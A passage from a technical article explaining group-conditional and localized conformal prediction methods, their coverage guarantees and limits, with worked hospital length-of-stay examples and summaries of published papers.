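For a group G with probability at least δ, a miss can happen only if the method dropped G in step 2 or the new error exceeds G's own threshold. The first has probability at most 1/n, and the second has probability at most α − 1/n by the usual ranking argument, so the probability of a miss is at most α. Using the largest threshold can only widen the interval, so the guarantee holds for all the large groups at once, even if they overlap.

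In the earlier hospital example with α = 0.1, suppose the collection consists of the easy patients, the hard patients and all patients. With plenty of data, hard patients get their own threshold of 4.93 days, which raises their coverage from 48% to 90%. Easy patients get the larger of their own threshold, 1.64 days, and the shared one, 1.93 days, so their coverage stays at 95%.

The method becomes too conservative if the collection of groups is too flexible. Suppose the collection contains every possible group, with n = 1,000, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1 as before. For any new patient, some group contains that patient and exactly the 63 calibration patients with the largest errors. That group's threshold is the 61st smallest of those 63 errors, which is the third largest error in the whole calibration set. Every patient therefore gets the same very wide interval, and marginal coverage is about 99.7%,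 which is even higher than the 99.5% that Lemma 1 requires.

### How much data a collection needs

Two theorems describe when a restricted collection helps. Theorem 4 gives a lower bound. Suppose that

- the almost-everywhere VC dimension of the collection is at least 2n + 2, where n is the number of labelled examples;
- the method guarantees coverage of 1 − α in every group of the collection with probability at least δ, for all exchangeable data and not only for independent draws;
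- the distribution of inputs has a density, so it does not concentrate on single points or on lower-dimensional surfaces.

Then the average length obeys the same lower bound as in Theorem 2, so restricting the groups does not improve the bound. The number 2n + 2 comes from the proof, which needs a group that contains n + 1 given inputs and excludes n + 1 others. A collection with this dimension has such a group for almost every choice of inputs. If the guarantee covers only independent draws, Barber and colleagues' proof of a similar result requires a dimension far larger than n².

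Balls in a high-dimensional space easily meet the first condition. A language model can represent a prompt as an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar prompts. Suppose the embedding has 4,096 numbers, and a method uses 1,000 labelled prompts to predict a numerical answer, such as a user's rating of the response. Balls in this space have dimension 4,097, well above 2n + 2 = 2,002. If the other two conditions also hold, guaranteeing 95% coverage in every ball that contains 10% of prompts requires intervals at least as long, on average, as guaranteeing it for every group of that size. When the errors are normal, that again means ±2.81 standard deviations.

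The other two conditions are restrictive here. Real prompts are finite strings, so their embeddings do not strictly have a density, and they may lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. For independent draws, the available result does not apply to this example, because n² is a million. The calculation therefore suggests that "similar prompts" can be almost as flexible a category as "any prompts", but it does not prove that local guarantees must fail for language models.

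Theorem 5 covers the opposite case, in which the VC dimension is well below δn/ln²n. With probability at least 1 − 1/n, the largest-threshold interval is then close to the one that the same rule would give if the true error distribution in each group were known. More precisely, it lies between two such ideal intervals with slightly different values of α and δ. These ideal intervals need not be the shortest possible, because they use the same fitted model and still take the largest threshold. They approach the shortest possible length if the errors also have the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution at every input and the model's estimate of the mean converges to the truth. In the normal example, the half-width would then approach 1.96 days instead of 2.81.

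The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it only roughly indicates how much data is enough. For δ = 0.1, the quantity δn/ln²n is about 2 when n = 1,000 and about 75 when n = 100,000. Age ranges have dimension 2, so they need more than 1,000 examples for the theorem to give a useful guarantee, and 100,000 is ample. For balls in 4,096 dimensions, δn/ln²n does not reach the dimension until n is above 10 million. The lower bound stops applying at 2,048 examples, so the two theorems leave the wide range in between unresolved.

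Finding the largest threshold over all balls that contain a given input may also be very slow, and Barber and colleagues leave finding an efficient algorithm as an open question. The search is trivial with a short list of named groups, and most practical methods use such a list.

### Bounding an average of powers

Another way to weaken the requirement is to keep a rich collection of neighbourhoods but allow some of them to have low coverage. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (Lee and Ren, 2025) does this by bounding the k-th moment of the miscoverage, which is the average of its k-th power.

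Let α(x) be the probability of a miss at input x once the data and the threshold are fixed. For a weight function f that is never negative, define the weighted miscoverage

ᾱ(f) = E[f(X) α(X)] / E[f(X)].

If f equals 1 inside a ball and 0 outside, ᾱ(f) is the miscoverage in that ball. If f is a smooth bump centred at z, it is an average of α(x) that gives more weight to inputs near z. The user chooses a distribution over such functions, for example by centring the bump on a randomly chosen patient. The guarantee is then

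E[ᾱ(f)ᵏ] ≤ αᵏ,

where the average is over both the choice of f and the data. It holds for every distribution and with a finite number of examples, except that the method must replace E[f(X)] with an estimate from the training inputs.

Larger values of k penalise high miscoverage more heavily. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a randomly chosen neighbourhood has miscoverage of ε or more is at most (α/ε)ᵏ. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, this bound is 50% when k = 1, 25% when k = 2 and 12.5% when k = 3.

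For k = 2, the method uses pairs of examples to estimate a squared probability. It draws n/2 weight functions and assigns two calibration examples to each. For a given threshold, the chance that two independent examples are both misses is the square of the chance that one is. The method therefore computes the weighted fraction of pairs in which both examples are misses, adds a small correction for the unseen test pair, and chooses the lowest threshold at which the result is at most α². Larger k requires groups of k examples and many more examples in total. With α = 0.1 and constant weights, the correction alone requires at least 200 calibration examples for k = 2 and at least 500,000 for k = 5. Lee and Ren recommend k = 2.

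The result is still a single threshold for all inputs, so with the absolute error as the score, every patient gets an interval of the same width. In the hospital example, let f pick out the group, easy or hard, of a randomly chosen patient. Under ordinary split conformal prediction, the average squared miscoverage is 0.030, three times the permitted 0.01. To meet the bound, the threshold must rise from 1.93 to about 3.0 days. This raises coverage from 48% to 68% for hard patients and from 95% to 99.7% for easy patients. Coverage of hard patients is still far below 90%, which the guarantee permits because they are only a tenth of admissions.

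Lee and Ren's simulations show the same trade-off. In one, the standard deviation of the answer jumps from 1 to 5 on the last fifth of the input range. When the scores were absolute errors from a linear model, split conformal prediction had miscoverage far above the 20% target on some inputs, and their method reduced it by widening the intervals everywhere. When the score adapted to the spread of the answers, the two methods gave similar sets. Lee and Ren also tested both methods on predicting the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, from seven features. Their method kept the estimated weighted miscoverage below the target in almost all neighbourhoods, while split conformal prediction did not.

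Lee and Ren contrast their guarantee with coverage for all large subgroups, which they say forces infinite width even with unlimited data. This overstates the theorem of Barber and colleagues, whose lower bound on width is finite in some cases, including the normal one. The real advantage of the moment bound is that it allows low coverage in some neighbourhoods, and so avoids the extra width needed to protect every one.

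Moments can also describe the coverage of an existing method. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, bounds how often coverage at an input falls below a given level, using Markov's inequality and Cantelli's, which also takes the variance into account. In the hospital example, Markov's inequality implies that at most 19% of patients have miscoverage of 52% or more. Cantelli's lowers that limit to 10%, which is exactly the share of hard patients. Colombo proposes the variance of conditional coverage as a practical measure of how unevenly a method performs. A small variance would mean that few patients have very low coverage, but the hospital could not use a large one to identify those patients. The hospital has to specify hard patients as a group to bring their coverage up to 90% without widening everyone else's intervals.

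## Coverage for chosen groups and chosen reweightings

A hospital that can name the groups it cares about needs a guarantee only for those groups. If they do not overlap, it can run split conformal prediction separately in each one and give each new patient their own group's threshold. The ranking argument then gives coverage of at least 1 − α within each group.

With plenty of calibration data, the easy patients in the earlier example get a threshold of 1.64 days and the hard patients get one of 4.93 days. The average half-width rises only from 1.93 to 1.97 days, because narrower intervals for the many easy patients nearly offset wider ones for the few hard patients.

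Statisticians call this Mondrian conformal prediction. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) traces the name to the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known canvases consist of separate rectangles. Each group can have its own miscoverage level. According to *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression* (2023), each can also have its own score, or even its own conformal method.

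### How small a group can be

Each group needs at least (1 − α)/α calibration examples of its own to get a finite threshold. That minimum is 9 examples for α = 0.1 and 99 for α = 0.01.

Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, prove that no deterministic threshold rule can lower this minimum if it ignores the order of the examples and uses only the group's own calibration data. Suppose such a rule returns a finite threshold for some set of m examples. If we add one more example with a score above that threshold and shuffle all m + 1, the added example is the test example with probability 1/(m + 1), and the rule then fails to cover it. When m is below (1 − α)/α, this probability is greater than α, so the rule violates its guarantee. The argument need not apply to a rule that also uses data from other groups.

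Groups with slightly more examples than the minimum get finite but rather conservative thresholds. With 15 examples and α = 0.1, coverage is 15/16, or about 94%.

Small groups also make coverage less predictable. With 1,000 calibration patients, about 100 of them hard, the threshold for hard patients is roughly the 91st smallest of 100 scores. Across calibration sets, coverage of future hard patients averages 90%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. A hospital that calibrates once can therefore expect to cover between 84% and 95% of them.

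### Groups defined by the answer

A group can also depend on the answer, even though the hospital does not know the answer when it makes a prediction. For each candidate answer, the method finds the group the patient would belong to if that answer were correct, and compares the candidate's score with that group's threshold. Label-conditional prediction is the special case in which each label forms its own group.

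Suppose 2% of patients have a certain disease. Always predicting "healthy" gives 98% marginal coverage but misses every ill patient. Label-conditional prediction computes one threshold from ill calibration patients and another from healthy ones. The prediction set includes each label whose score is within that label's threshold. With α = 0.1, the sets of at least 90% of ill patients include "ill". Vovk notes that this lets users control the equivalents of false negatives and false positives separately. To miss at most 1% of ill patients, a hospital could set α = 0.01 for that label, provided its calibration set included at least 99 ill patients.

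This guarantee is still an average over all ill patients, so the method could miss most of those with unusual symptoms. It also requires a lot of calibration data when there are many labels. At α = 0.1, each label needs at least nine calibration examples for its threshold to be finite, so a classifier with 1,000 labels needs at least 9,000.

### Overlapping groups

Most patients belong to several groups at once, such as women, people over 65 and emergency admissions. One could put patients with the same combination of memberships in one cell and calibrate each cell separately. Four groups create at most 16 cells. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) reports a simulation of this size, in which methods that fitted a coefficient for each combination covered all four groups accurately and ordinary split conformal prediction did worse.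 But m overlapping groups can create 2ᵐ cells, as Aldirawi and Guo point out, so twenty groups could create about a million, most of them nearly empty.

Jung, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Batch Multivalid Conformal Prediction*, instead give each group one coefficient and add up the coefficients of all the groups that a patient belongs to. The threshold for input x is

g(x) = sum of λ_G over all groups G that contain x.

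If the groups include the whole population, its coefficient acts as a baseline. The method chooses the coefficients by quantile regression, which minimises the average *pinball loss* on the calibration examples. For a score S and a threshold t, this loss is

- (1 − α)(S − t) if S is above t, so that the prediction set misses;
- α(t − S) if S is at or below t, so that the set covers.

With α = 0.1, a threshold one day too low incurs nine times the loss of one a day too high. Raising the threshold slightly increases the loss at rate α for each covered example and reduces it at rate 1 − α for each miss. With a single threshold, these effects balance when a fraction α of the examples are misses, so the threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the scores.

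The same reasoning works for groups. Changing λ_G moves the thresholds only for members of G. At the minimum, a small change in λ_G cannot reduce the loss, so a fraction α of the examples in G must be misses. This holds for all the groups at once, even when they overlap.

For example, suppose half of patients are emergencies, half are over 65, and the four combinations are equally common. The model predicts the mean correctly, and its errors are normal with the standard deviations in the table. With α = 0.1 and unlimited data, the regression gives a baseline threshold of 1.39 days and adds 2.79 days for an emergency and another 2.79 for being over 65.

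| Patients | Standard deviation (days) | Threshold (days) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1.39 | 84% |
| Emergency only | 2 | 4.18 | 96% |
| Over 65 only | 2 | 4.18 | 96% |
| Both | 5 | 6.97 | 84% |

Coverage averages 90% for emergencies, for people over 65, and for patients overall. It is only 84% for people over 65 who arrive as emergencies, because the hospital did not name them as a group. If the hospital adds a coefficient for them, coverage becomes 90% in all four rows and their threshold rises to 8.22 days.

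Jung and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with ten yes-or-no features, each of which added a different amount of noise to the answer. Each value of each feature defined a group, which gave 20 overlapping groups. They used 15,000 calibration examples, about 15 for each of the 1,024 possible combinations of feature values, and aimed for 90% coverage. Over 50 runs, the regression covered every group at close to 90%. Split conformal prediction covered too few answers in noisy groups and too many in less noisy ones, while the largest-threshold method of Barber and colleagues covered too many in nearly all groups. The results were similar when they predicted incomes from 2018 US census data, with groups defined by race and sex.

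The coin toss between all possible answers and the empty set has 90% coverage in every group, so group coverage alone does not rule it out. Jung and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm that also aims for 90% coverage among examples that share the same threshold. The coin toss does not meet this aim, since its coverage is 100% when the threshold is infinite and 0% otherwise. The algorithm repeatedly finds a combination of group and threshold with poor coverage and shifts the threshold there. In the simulation it needed about 46 rounds on average, and its coverage of some groups was off by as much as one percentage point. The simpler regression did almost as well at equalising coverage across thresholds, although it does not guarantee this.

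The exact group guarantee assumes that the regression uses the true distribution. In practice, the regression uses a finite calibration set and slightly overfits it, so coverage tends to be lower for new patients than for the calibration patients. Split conformal prediction corrects for this by using n + 1 in place of n, but a threshold function with many coefficients needs a different correction.

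### Coverage as a collection of weighted averages

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, provide one, together with a more general way to describe what a group guarantee requires. Let f be any bounded function that assigns a weight to each input, and define the weighted coverage error as

E[f(X)(1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))],

where 1{Y ∈ C(X)} is 1 if the set covers and 0 if it misses. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at almost every input if and only if this error is zero for every f.

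To see why, let c(x) be the coverage probability at input x. The weighted error equals E[f(X)(c(X) − (1 − α))], which is zero for every f if c(x) is always 1 − α. Conversely, if the error is zero for every f, it is zero when f(x) is the coverage gap c(x) − (1 − α). The error is then the average squared gap, which is zero only if c(x) = 1 − α at almost every input.

Requiring zero error for fewer weight functions gives a weaker guarantee:

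| Weight functions | What zero error means |
|---|---|
| Constants | Exact marginal coverage |
| Combinations of group indicators (1 inside the group, 0 outside) | Exact coverage in each group |
| Combinations of d chosen features | Exact coverage under every reweighting that these features can express |
| All bounded functions | Exact conditional coverage |

A nonnegative weight function describes a population in which some inputs are more common than in the calibration data, while the distribution of answers at each input stays the same. Suppose hard cases rise from 10% to 30% of admissions, which corresponds to a weight of 3 on hard cases and 7/9 on easy ones. Coverage falls from 90% to 81% with the shared threshold of 1.93 days, but stays at 90% for any mix of easy and hard cases if each group has its own threshold. Weighted conformal prediction, an earlier method, handles a single reweighting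 that the user knows or estimates, while the method of Gibbs and colleagues handles every reweighting in the chosen class at once.

### Including the test point in the fit

Suppose the user chooses d features of the input, such as group indicators, age or income. The class F of weight functions consists of all their linear combinations. To decide whether a candidate answer y belongs in the prediction set for a new input x, the method of Gibbs and colleagues takes three steps:

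1. Compute the candidate's score, s(x, y), and add the new input with this score to the n calibration examples.
2. Find the function g in F that minimises the total pinball loss over all n + 1 examples.
3. Include y if s(x, y) ≤ g(x).

If the only feature is a constant, g is a single threshold and the method reduces to split conformal prediction. Otherwise the threshold varies with x.

The guarantee follows from the conditions for a minimum. Consider the fit that uses the true answer, and write S₁, …, Sₙ₊₁ for the n + 1 scores, with the new patient's last. Take any f in F and replace g by g + εf for a tiny ε. This changes the loss by αεf(Xᵢ) for each example that is covered and by −(1 − α)εf(Xᵢ) for each miss. Because g is a minimum, the changes must sum to zero:

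Σ f(Xᵢ)(1{Sᵢ ≤ g(Xᵢ)} − (1 − α)) = 0, summing over all n + 1 examples.

So the average weighted error over the n + 1 examples is exactly zero. The fit uses the new patient's data in the same way as everyone else's, and the examples are exchangeable, so each term in the sum has the same expected value, which must be zero. The expected value of the last term is the weighted coverage error, so that error is zero. The argument requires the fitted function g and the weight f to come from the same class.

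This derivation leaves out scores that lie exactly on the fitted function, where the pinball loss has a corner. A fit with d coefficients typically passes through about d scores, just as a line can pass through two points. The method counts these scores as covered, so they can only raise coverage when f is never negative. The full theorem therefore guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α under every non-negative reweighting in F, for independent draws from any distribution. If the scores also have a continuous distribution at each input, the theorem bounds the weighted error by d/(n + 1) times the expected largest value of |f(Xᵢ)|.

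For a collection of groups, this becomes

1 − α ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X), given X ∈ G) ≤ 1 − α + |𝒢|/((n + 1)P(G)),

where |𝒢| is the number of groups and P(G) is the probability that an input falls in G.

Suppose there are 20 groups, one of which contains 5% of inputs, and α = 0.1. With n = 2,000, the last term is 20/(2,001 × 0.05), or 0.20. The bounds on that group's coverage are then 90% and 110%, so the theorem allows the method to cover the whole group by returning very large sets. With n = 20,000, the term falls to 0.02, and coverage must be between 90% and 92%.

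The upper bound can be very loose. If the 20 groups do not overlap, the method calibrates each one separately, and with n = 2,000, coverage in the 5% group exceeds 90% by at most about one percentage point. The bound depends on the number of independent features, d, which can be smaller than the number of groups. In one simulation, Gibbs and colleagues used as groups all 55 intervals with endpoints at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 5. Ten half-unit intervals generate them all, so d is only 10. Their method adapted the width of its prediction intervals to the data and had 90% coverage in the groups they examined, while split conformal prediction achieved this only on average.

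A randomised version of the method has exactly 1 − α coverage in every group. But every version needs some data from each group. When α = 0.1 and an input belongs to a group with fewer than nine calibration examples, the unrandomised method returns every possible answer, because raising that group's coefficient to meet the candidate's score always reduces the loss.

Gibbs and colleagues compared their method with the plain regression of Jung and colleagues in a simulation with one yes-or-no feature per input variable. Plain regression had clearly low coverage when there were 5% or 10% as many features as calibration examples. Gibbs and colleagues' method fixed this by including the test point in the regression. Its unrandomised version covered slightly more than 90%, and its randomised version covered 90% at every sample size.

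### When the class of weights is too rich

Specifying more features extends the guarantee. But once there are as many independent features as examples, the regression can fit every score exactly, including the score of any candidate answer, so the prediction set contains every possible answer. This agrees with the impossibility theorem for conditional coverage.

To work with richer classes, Gibbs and colleagues penalize variation in the threshold function. In their main version, the function is an unpenalized linear combination of d features plus a flexible function h built from a *kernel* K(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. The penalty is λ‖h‖², where ‖h‖ is larger for functions that vary more and the user chooses λ.

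The penalty prevents the thresholds from adapting fully, so coverage is no longer exactly 1 − α for every weight function. However, the size of the error follows from the same conditions for a minimum. Take the weight function f(x′) = K(x, x′), which emphasises inputs similar to x. Apart from a small term for scores on the fitted function, coverage under this weighting is approximately

1 − α − 2λh(x)/(average similarity of the calibration inputs to x).

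If h(x) is positive, coverage near x is too low because the penalty has kept the threshold there from rising far enough. For example, with α = 0.1, λ = 1, h(x) = 0.01 and an average similarity of 0.4, estimated coverage near x is 85%. Weight functions that use only the unpenalised features have no such error. The user can therefore leave the most important features unpenalised to get near-exact coverage for them, and monitor coverage for the rest.

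Gibbs and colleagues tested this on a data set of US communities, predicting violent crime per head from population, unemployment, income, age and racial composition. They left the percentages of Black, White, Hispanic and Asian residents unpenalised and used a kernel for all the variables together. Each of 200 random splits had 650 communities for training, 650 for calibration and 694 for testing. The method achieved its 90% target overall and when they weighted communities by each of the four percentages, while split conformal prediction achieved it only overall. Coverage also improved in communities where a group's share was in the top half, top 30% or top 10%, although these were not among the named groups.

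The estimated errors showed that coverage was too low in communities with many older residents and too high in those with high incomes. At two points examined closely, the estimates matched coverage on the test data well. However, the weighting around each point was broad, roughly equivalent to using 275 of the 694 test communities, so the experiment is better evidence about large regions than about individual communities.

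### Groups with uncertain membership

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) allows groups that overlap and depend on the answer. The regression methods above allow overlap but define groups by the input alone, while Mondrian prediction lets groups depend on the answer but not overlap. The Kandinsky method fits a threshold g(x, y) that depends on both the input and the candidate answer, and includes y if s(x, y) ≤ g(x, y).

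Their method also allows partial membership, which is useful when the hospital wants equal coverage for groups that its records do not identify. If it does not record patients' ethnicity, for example, it can replace the zeros and ones of the group indicators with the probabilities that a patient with a given input and answer belongs to each ethnic group. The guarantee then applies to the actual groups if the probabilities are correct, but the hospital would have to estimate them from other data.

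Like Jung and colleagues, Bairaktari and colleagues fit one regression and reuse it for every test input. With high probability over the calibration set, the coverage error in each group shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the average number of calibration examples per group. The earlier bound of Jung and colleagues shrinks only in proportion to 1/m^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data instead of four. Bairaktari and colleagues also follow Gibbs and colleagues in describing a version that includes the test point in the fit. This version has a smaller average error but needs more computation.

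They tested partial membership by predicting incomes in up to 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration examples per state and the state withheld from the test inputs. Their method had the smallest average coverage error across states. In a second test, a classifier detected toxic comments, with 16 groups defined by the label and the demographic group that the comment mentioned. Their method was the most accurate with more than 500 calibration examples per group. With 250, label-conditional prediction did better, probably because it had just two thresholds to estimate.

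### Larger sets and slower predictions

Each additional feature lets the regression fit more noise. Gibbs and colleagues simulated data in which the features were unrelated to the answer, so a constant threshold would have been ideal. As they added features, their prediction sets grew and the worst error among the weighted averages increased, although marginal coverage remained accurate. Plain quantile regression had larger worst-case errors.

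Relevant features don't necessarily make the sets larger. On the communities data, a version that used all the variables as features produced shorter intervals than split conformal prediction when the score came from an ordinary linear regression. When the score already adapted to the spread of the answers, the lengths were similar. The effect on set size therefore depends on whether the features predict where the model's errors are large, and adding dozens of groups as a precaution may do more harm than good.

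Including the test point also takes more computation, because the fit depends on both the new input and the candidate answer. Gibbs and colleagues avoid refitting for every candidate. They prove that if their procedure accepts an answer with a given score, it also accepts every answer with a lower score, so it only needs to find the highest acceptable score. It can do this by binary search or by updating one initial fit with standard linear programming tools.

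The remaining computation can be substantial. Duchi's *Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares the methods on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images with 100 labels. The experiment used 10,000 calibration images and ten random combinations of the classifier's internal features, and measured coverage among test images in the top or bottom fifth of each combination. A constant threshold gave uneven coverage across these groups. Plain quantile regression and the method of Gibbs and colleagues both stayed close to 90%, but overall plain regression was slightly below and Gibbs's method slightly above. Plain regression was about 8,000 times faster than Gibbs's method. For a service that answers many queries, that speed could matter more than a small loss of coverage, especially if the number of features is small relative to the calibration set.

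### Limits for one calibration set

The lower bound of Gibbs and colleagues is an average over calibration sets, so a hospital that calibrates once may have lower coverage in some groups. Areces, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference*, prove that some error of this kind is unavoidable. They consider weight functions that take only the values 1 and −1 and have VC dimension d. Once the calibration data are fixed, the expected worst weighted error of any method that thresholds a given score is, for some distribution, at least a constant times

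√(dα(1 − α)/n).

This holds even if the scores have smooth, well-behaved distributions. Allowing both a lower and an upper threshold for the score improves only the constant.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are d = 20 separate groups of equal size and n = 2,000. Each group's threshold depends on about 100 examples, so coverage in a typical group differs from its target by about √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or 3 percentage points, which matches the formula. With n = 20,000, both values fall to about 1 point. These errors are positive for some calibration sets and negative for others, so they largely cancel when averaged over calibration sets, and the error in the average guarantee can be much smaller, of order d/n.

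Areces and colleagues also show that plain quantile regression nearly matches their lower bound. Duchi strengthens this by proving that, with high probability over the calibration set, miscoverage in every group G exceeds α by at most a constant times

√(αd log n/(nP(G))),

plus a smaller term. Unlike the bound of Jung and colleagues, this needs no assumption that the scores have a smooth distribution. Better algorithms can therefore improve coverage only slightly once the calibration data are fixed. A hospital that wants more reliable coverage in each group needs more data or fewer groups, or it can accept wider intervals by choosing a smaller α. Whether plain regression can keep its speed without its tendency to cover too little remains an open question, according to Duchi.

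### Choosing the groups

All of these guarantees depend on choosing the right groups or features beforehand. In the table of emergency and older patients, patients who belonged to both groups had 84% coverage even though the method met its guarantees. Neither more data nor the randomised version would have changed this.

One can learn features instead of naming groups by hand. Gibbs and colleagues did so for a neural network that uses microscope images of cells to identify which of 1,339 genetic treatments the cells received. The images came from 51 experiments on four types of cell, and small differences in laboratory conditions affected the network's accuracy. The experiments themselves could not serve as groups for new images without experiment labels, so Gibbs and colleagues trained a second model to predict which experiment an image came from and used its predicted probabilities as features.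 Split conformal prediction had very uneven coverage across experiments and cell types, while their method came close to 90% on all of them. The same approach can use features of a prompt to a language model.

The coverage guarantee is exact for the learned features, but coverage within an actual experiment depends on how well those features identify the experiment. The second model must also use different data from the calibration set. A hospital could instead use the penalised method's estimated errors to find patients with low coverage, then add a feature for them. Gibbs and colleagues think small adjustments of this kind are usually harmless, but the theory assumes the features are fixed in advance, and repeated adjustments could overfit the calibration data.

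## Coverage near the test input

Methods for named groups require the hospital to decide in advance which patients to compare. The hospital could instead compare each new patient with the most similar calibration patients. Methods that do this build on weighted conformal prediction, which dates from 2019 and handles a single known reweighting.

### One known reweighting

Suppose new patients have a different distribution of inputs from the calibration patients, but the distribution of answers at each input is the same. Let w(x) be how common input x is among new patients divided by how common it is among calibration patients. Weighted conformal prediction weights calibration example i by w(Xᵢ) and the new example by w(X), then scales all n + 1 weights to sum to 1. The threshold q is the smallest value for which the calibration examples with scores up to q have a total weight of at least 1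 − α. If the calibration weights sum to less than 1 − α, q is infinite.

This works because, if the examples are independent and we see all n + 1 without knowing which one is new, the probability that example i is the new one equals its weight. The new score is therefore a random draw from the weighted scores, and it exceeds their 1 − α quantile with probability at most α. Since the new score is unknown, the method sets it to infinity, which can only raise the threshold.

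In the earlier example, hard cases rise from 10% to 30% of admissions. With plenty of data, the weights raise the threshold from 1.93 to 2.95 days and bring overall coverage from 81% back to 90%. The guarantee is still an average over the new mix, so it allows the new threshold to cover 99.7% of easy patients but only about 67% of hard ones.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025) show in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* that wrong weights reduce coverage by at most half the average absolute difference between the assumed and true weights. If the hospital expects 20% hard cases and gets 30%, the bound allows coverage to fall to 80%, though in this example it falls only to 86%.

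### Weighting calibration examples by similarity

A patient aged 60 might want the reweighting that favours people of about their own age. A *kernel* H(x, x′) gives such weights. The box kernel gives equal weight to all inputs within a distance h of x, called the *bandwidth*, and none to the rest. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2h²), declines smoothly with distance. A large bandwidth gives nearly equal weights and so nearly the same threshold for everyone, while a small one may leave too few neighbours for a finite threshold.

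The simplest local method centres the kernel on the new input and takes the weighted quantile as before. With a box kernel and h = 5 years, a patient aged 60 gets a threshold from calibration patients aged 55 to 65. This method can lose even marginal coverage.

*Localized Conformal Prediction* (Guan, 2021) gives an example that we restate in terms of patients. Suppose the model perfectly predicts the length of stay for one central type of patient. There are also 20 outer types, whose errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 day. Each outer type is close to the central type but not to any other outer type. Central patients make up 31% of admissions and each outer type about 3.4%.

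For an outer patient, 90% of the neighbours are then central patients, whose scores are all zero. With α = 0.1 and plenty of data, the threshold is practically zero, so the prediction sets for nearly all outer patients exclude the true outcome. Marginal coverage is 31% instead of 90%, and it would be 8% with 100 outer types in the same arrangement.

The weights give 90% coverage for a patient drawn at random from the neighbourhood, who in this case is usually a central patient, but the hospital needs an interval for the outer patient on whom the neighbourhood is centred. The simple method can also cover too often, because the prediction set contains every possible answer if the bandwidth is so small that the new patient's own weight exceeds α.

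### Adjusting the quantile level

Guan restores marginal coverage by changing the level of the local quantile. Hore and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction with local weights*, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method is a form of full conformal prediction with a new score. For a candidate answer y, it works as follows:

1. Add the new input, with y as its answer, to the calibration examples.
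2. Centre the kernel on each of the n + 1 examples in turn. Compute that example's local rank, which is the share of the weight around it that belongs to examples with lower scores.
3. Include y if the new example's local rank is no higher than the 1 − α quantile of all n + 1 local ranks.

The method computes every example's local rank in the same way, so the ranks are exchangeable, and the usual ranking argument gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. In the example, central patients have a local rank of 0 and outer patients have local ranks between 0.9 and 1. The 90% quantile of these ranks is about 0.986, so the method uses the 98.6% local quantile. It covers every central patient and about 86% of outer ones, or 90% overall. Guan also gives an algorithm that avoids testing every candidate separately.

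The guarantee remains marginal, and Guan's results about local coverage need further assumptions. Gibbs and colleagues tested Guan's method on their data set of US communities. Marginal coverage was accurate, but coverage under local reweightings differed noticeably from the target level. Their own method, using the same kernel to define its class of weight functions, gave similar results but could also estimate the size of the coverage errors.

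### Centring the weights on a random point

Hore and Barber change the centre of the kernel instead of the quantile level. Their method, randomly localized conformal prediction, requires a kernel for which H(x, ·) is a probability density. For a new input X, it takes four steps:

1. Draw a random point X̃ from the density H(X, ·), so that it usually lands near X.
2. Give calibration example i a weight proportional to H(Xᵢ, X̃) and the new example a weight proportional to H(X, X̃), scaled to sum to 1.
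3. Let q be the weighted 1 − α quantile of the scores, treating the new score as infinite.
4. Return every answer y with s(X, y) ≤ q.

For a patient aged 60 and a box kernel with h = 5 years, the method picks a centre at random between 55 and 65, say 63. It then computes the threshold from calibration patients aged 58 to 68.

The proof of marginal coverage holds the centre fixed. Given only that the centre is 63, the new patient must be between 58 and 68. Every age in that range was equally likely to produce this centre, so the new patient is like a random admission from that range. The calibration patients aged 58 to 68 are also random admissions from it. The ranking argument therefore gives coverage of at least 90% for each possible centre, and hence on average over centres.

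For a general kernel H, Bayes' rule implies that the density of the new input given X̃ = t is proportional to p(x)H(x, t), where p is the population density of inputs. The calibration data are independent of X̃, and the distribution of answers at each input is unchanged. Conditioning on X̃ = t therefore reweights the new input's distribution by the known function w(x) = H(x, t), and the method is exactly weighted conformal prediction with these weights.

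### Coverage within a set of inputs

Holding X̃ fixed is not the same as holding X fixed, so the proof does not give conditional coverage. It does give a bound for any set B of inputs. With a box kernel,

P(Y ∈ C(X), given X ∈ B) ≥ 1 − α − P(X is in B and within 2h of its boundary)/P(X ∈ B).

To derive the bound, we call a centre *deep* if every input within distance h of it lies in B. A deep centre can come only from an input in B, and misses have probability at most α given any centre. Deep centres therefore contribute at most α P(X ∈ B) to the probability of a miss in B. Any input in B whose centre is not deep lies within 2h of the boundary. In the worst case, the method misses on all of these inputs. Adding the two parts and dividing by P(X ∈ B) gives the bound.

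The numerator measures how often neighbourhoods may mix inputs from inside and outside B. For patients aged 40 to 60, with ages evenly spread and h = 1 year, the boundary region consists of ages 40 to 42 and 58 to 60. This region contains a fifth of the group, so the guaranteed coverage is only 70% when α = 0.1. With h = 3 months, it is 85%. The denominator makes the bound weaker for rare groups, unless the probability mass near their boundary is also small. A Gaussian kernel can place the centre far from the input, so Hore and Barber replace h with any chosen distance ε and add to the numerator the probability that the centre lands further than ε from the input.

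The same argument applies to smooth reweightings that the hospital does not know. With a box kernel, the lost coverage is at most h times the steepest slope of the weight function, divided by the function's average. Suppose ages are evenly spread from 25 to 75, and the new population has weights that rise steadily from 0.5 at age 25 to 1.5 at age 75. The slope is 0.02 per year and the average is 1, so with h = 1 year the loss is at most 2 percentage points. Weighted conformal prediction would avoid this loss, but it requires the weights.

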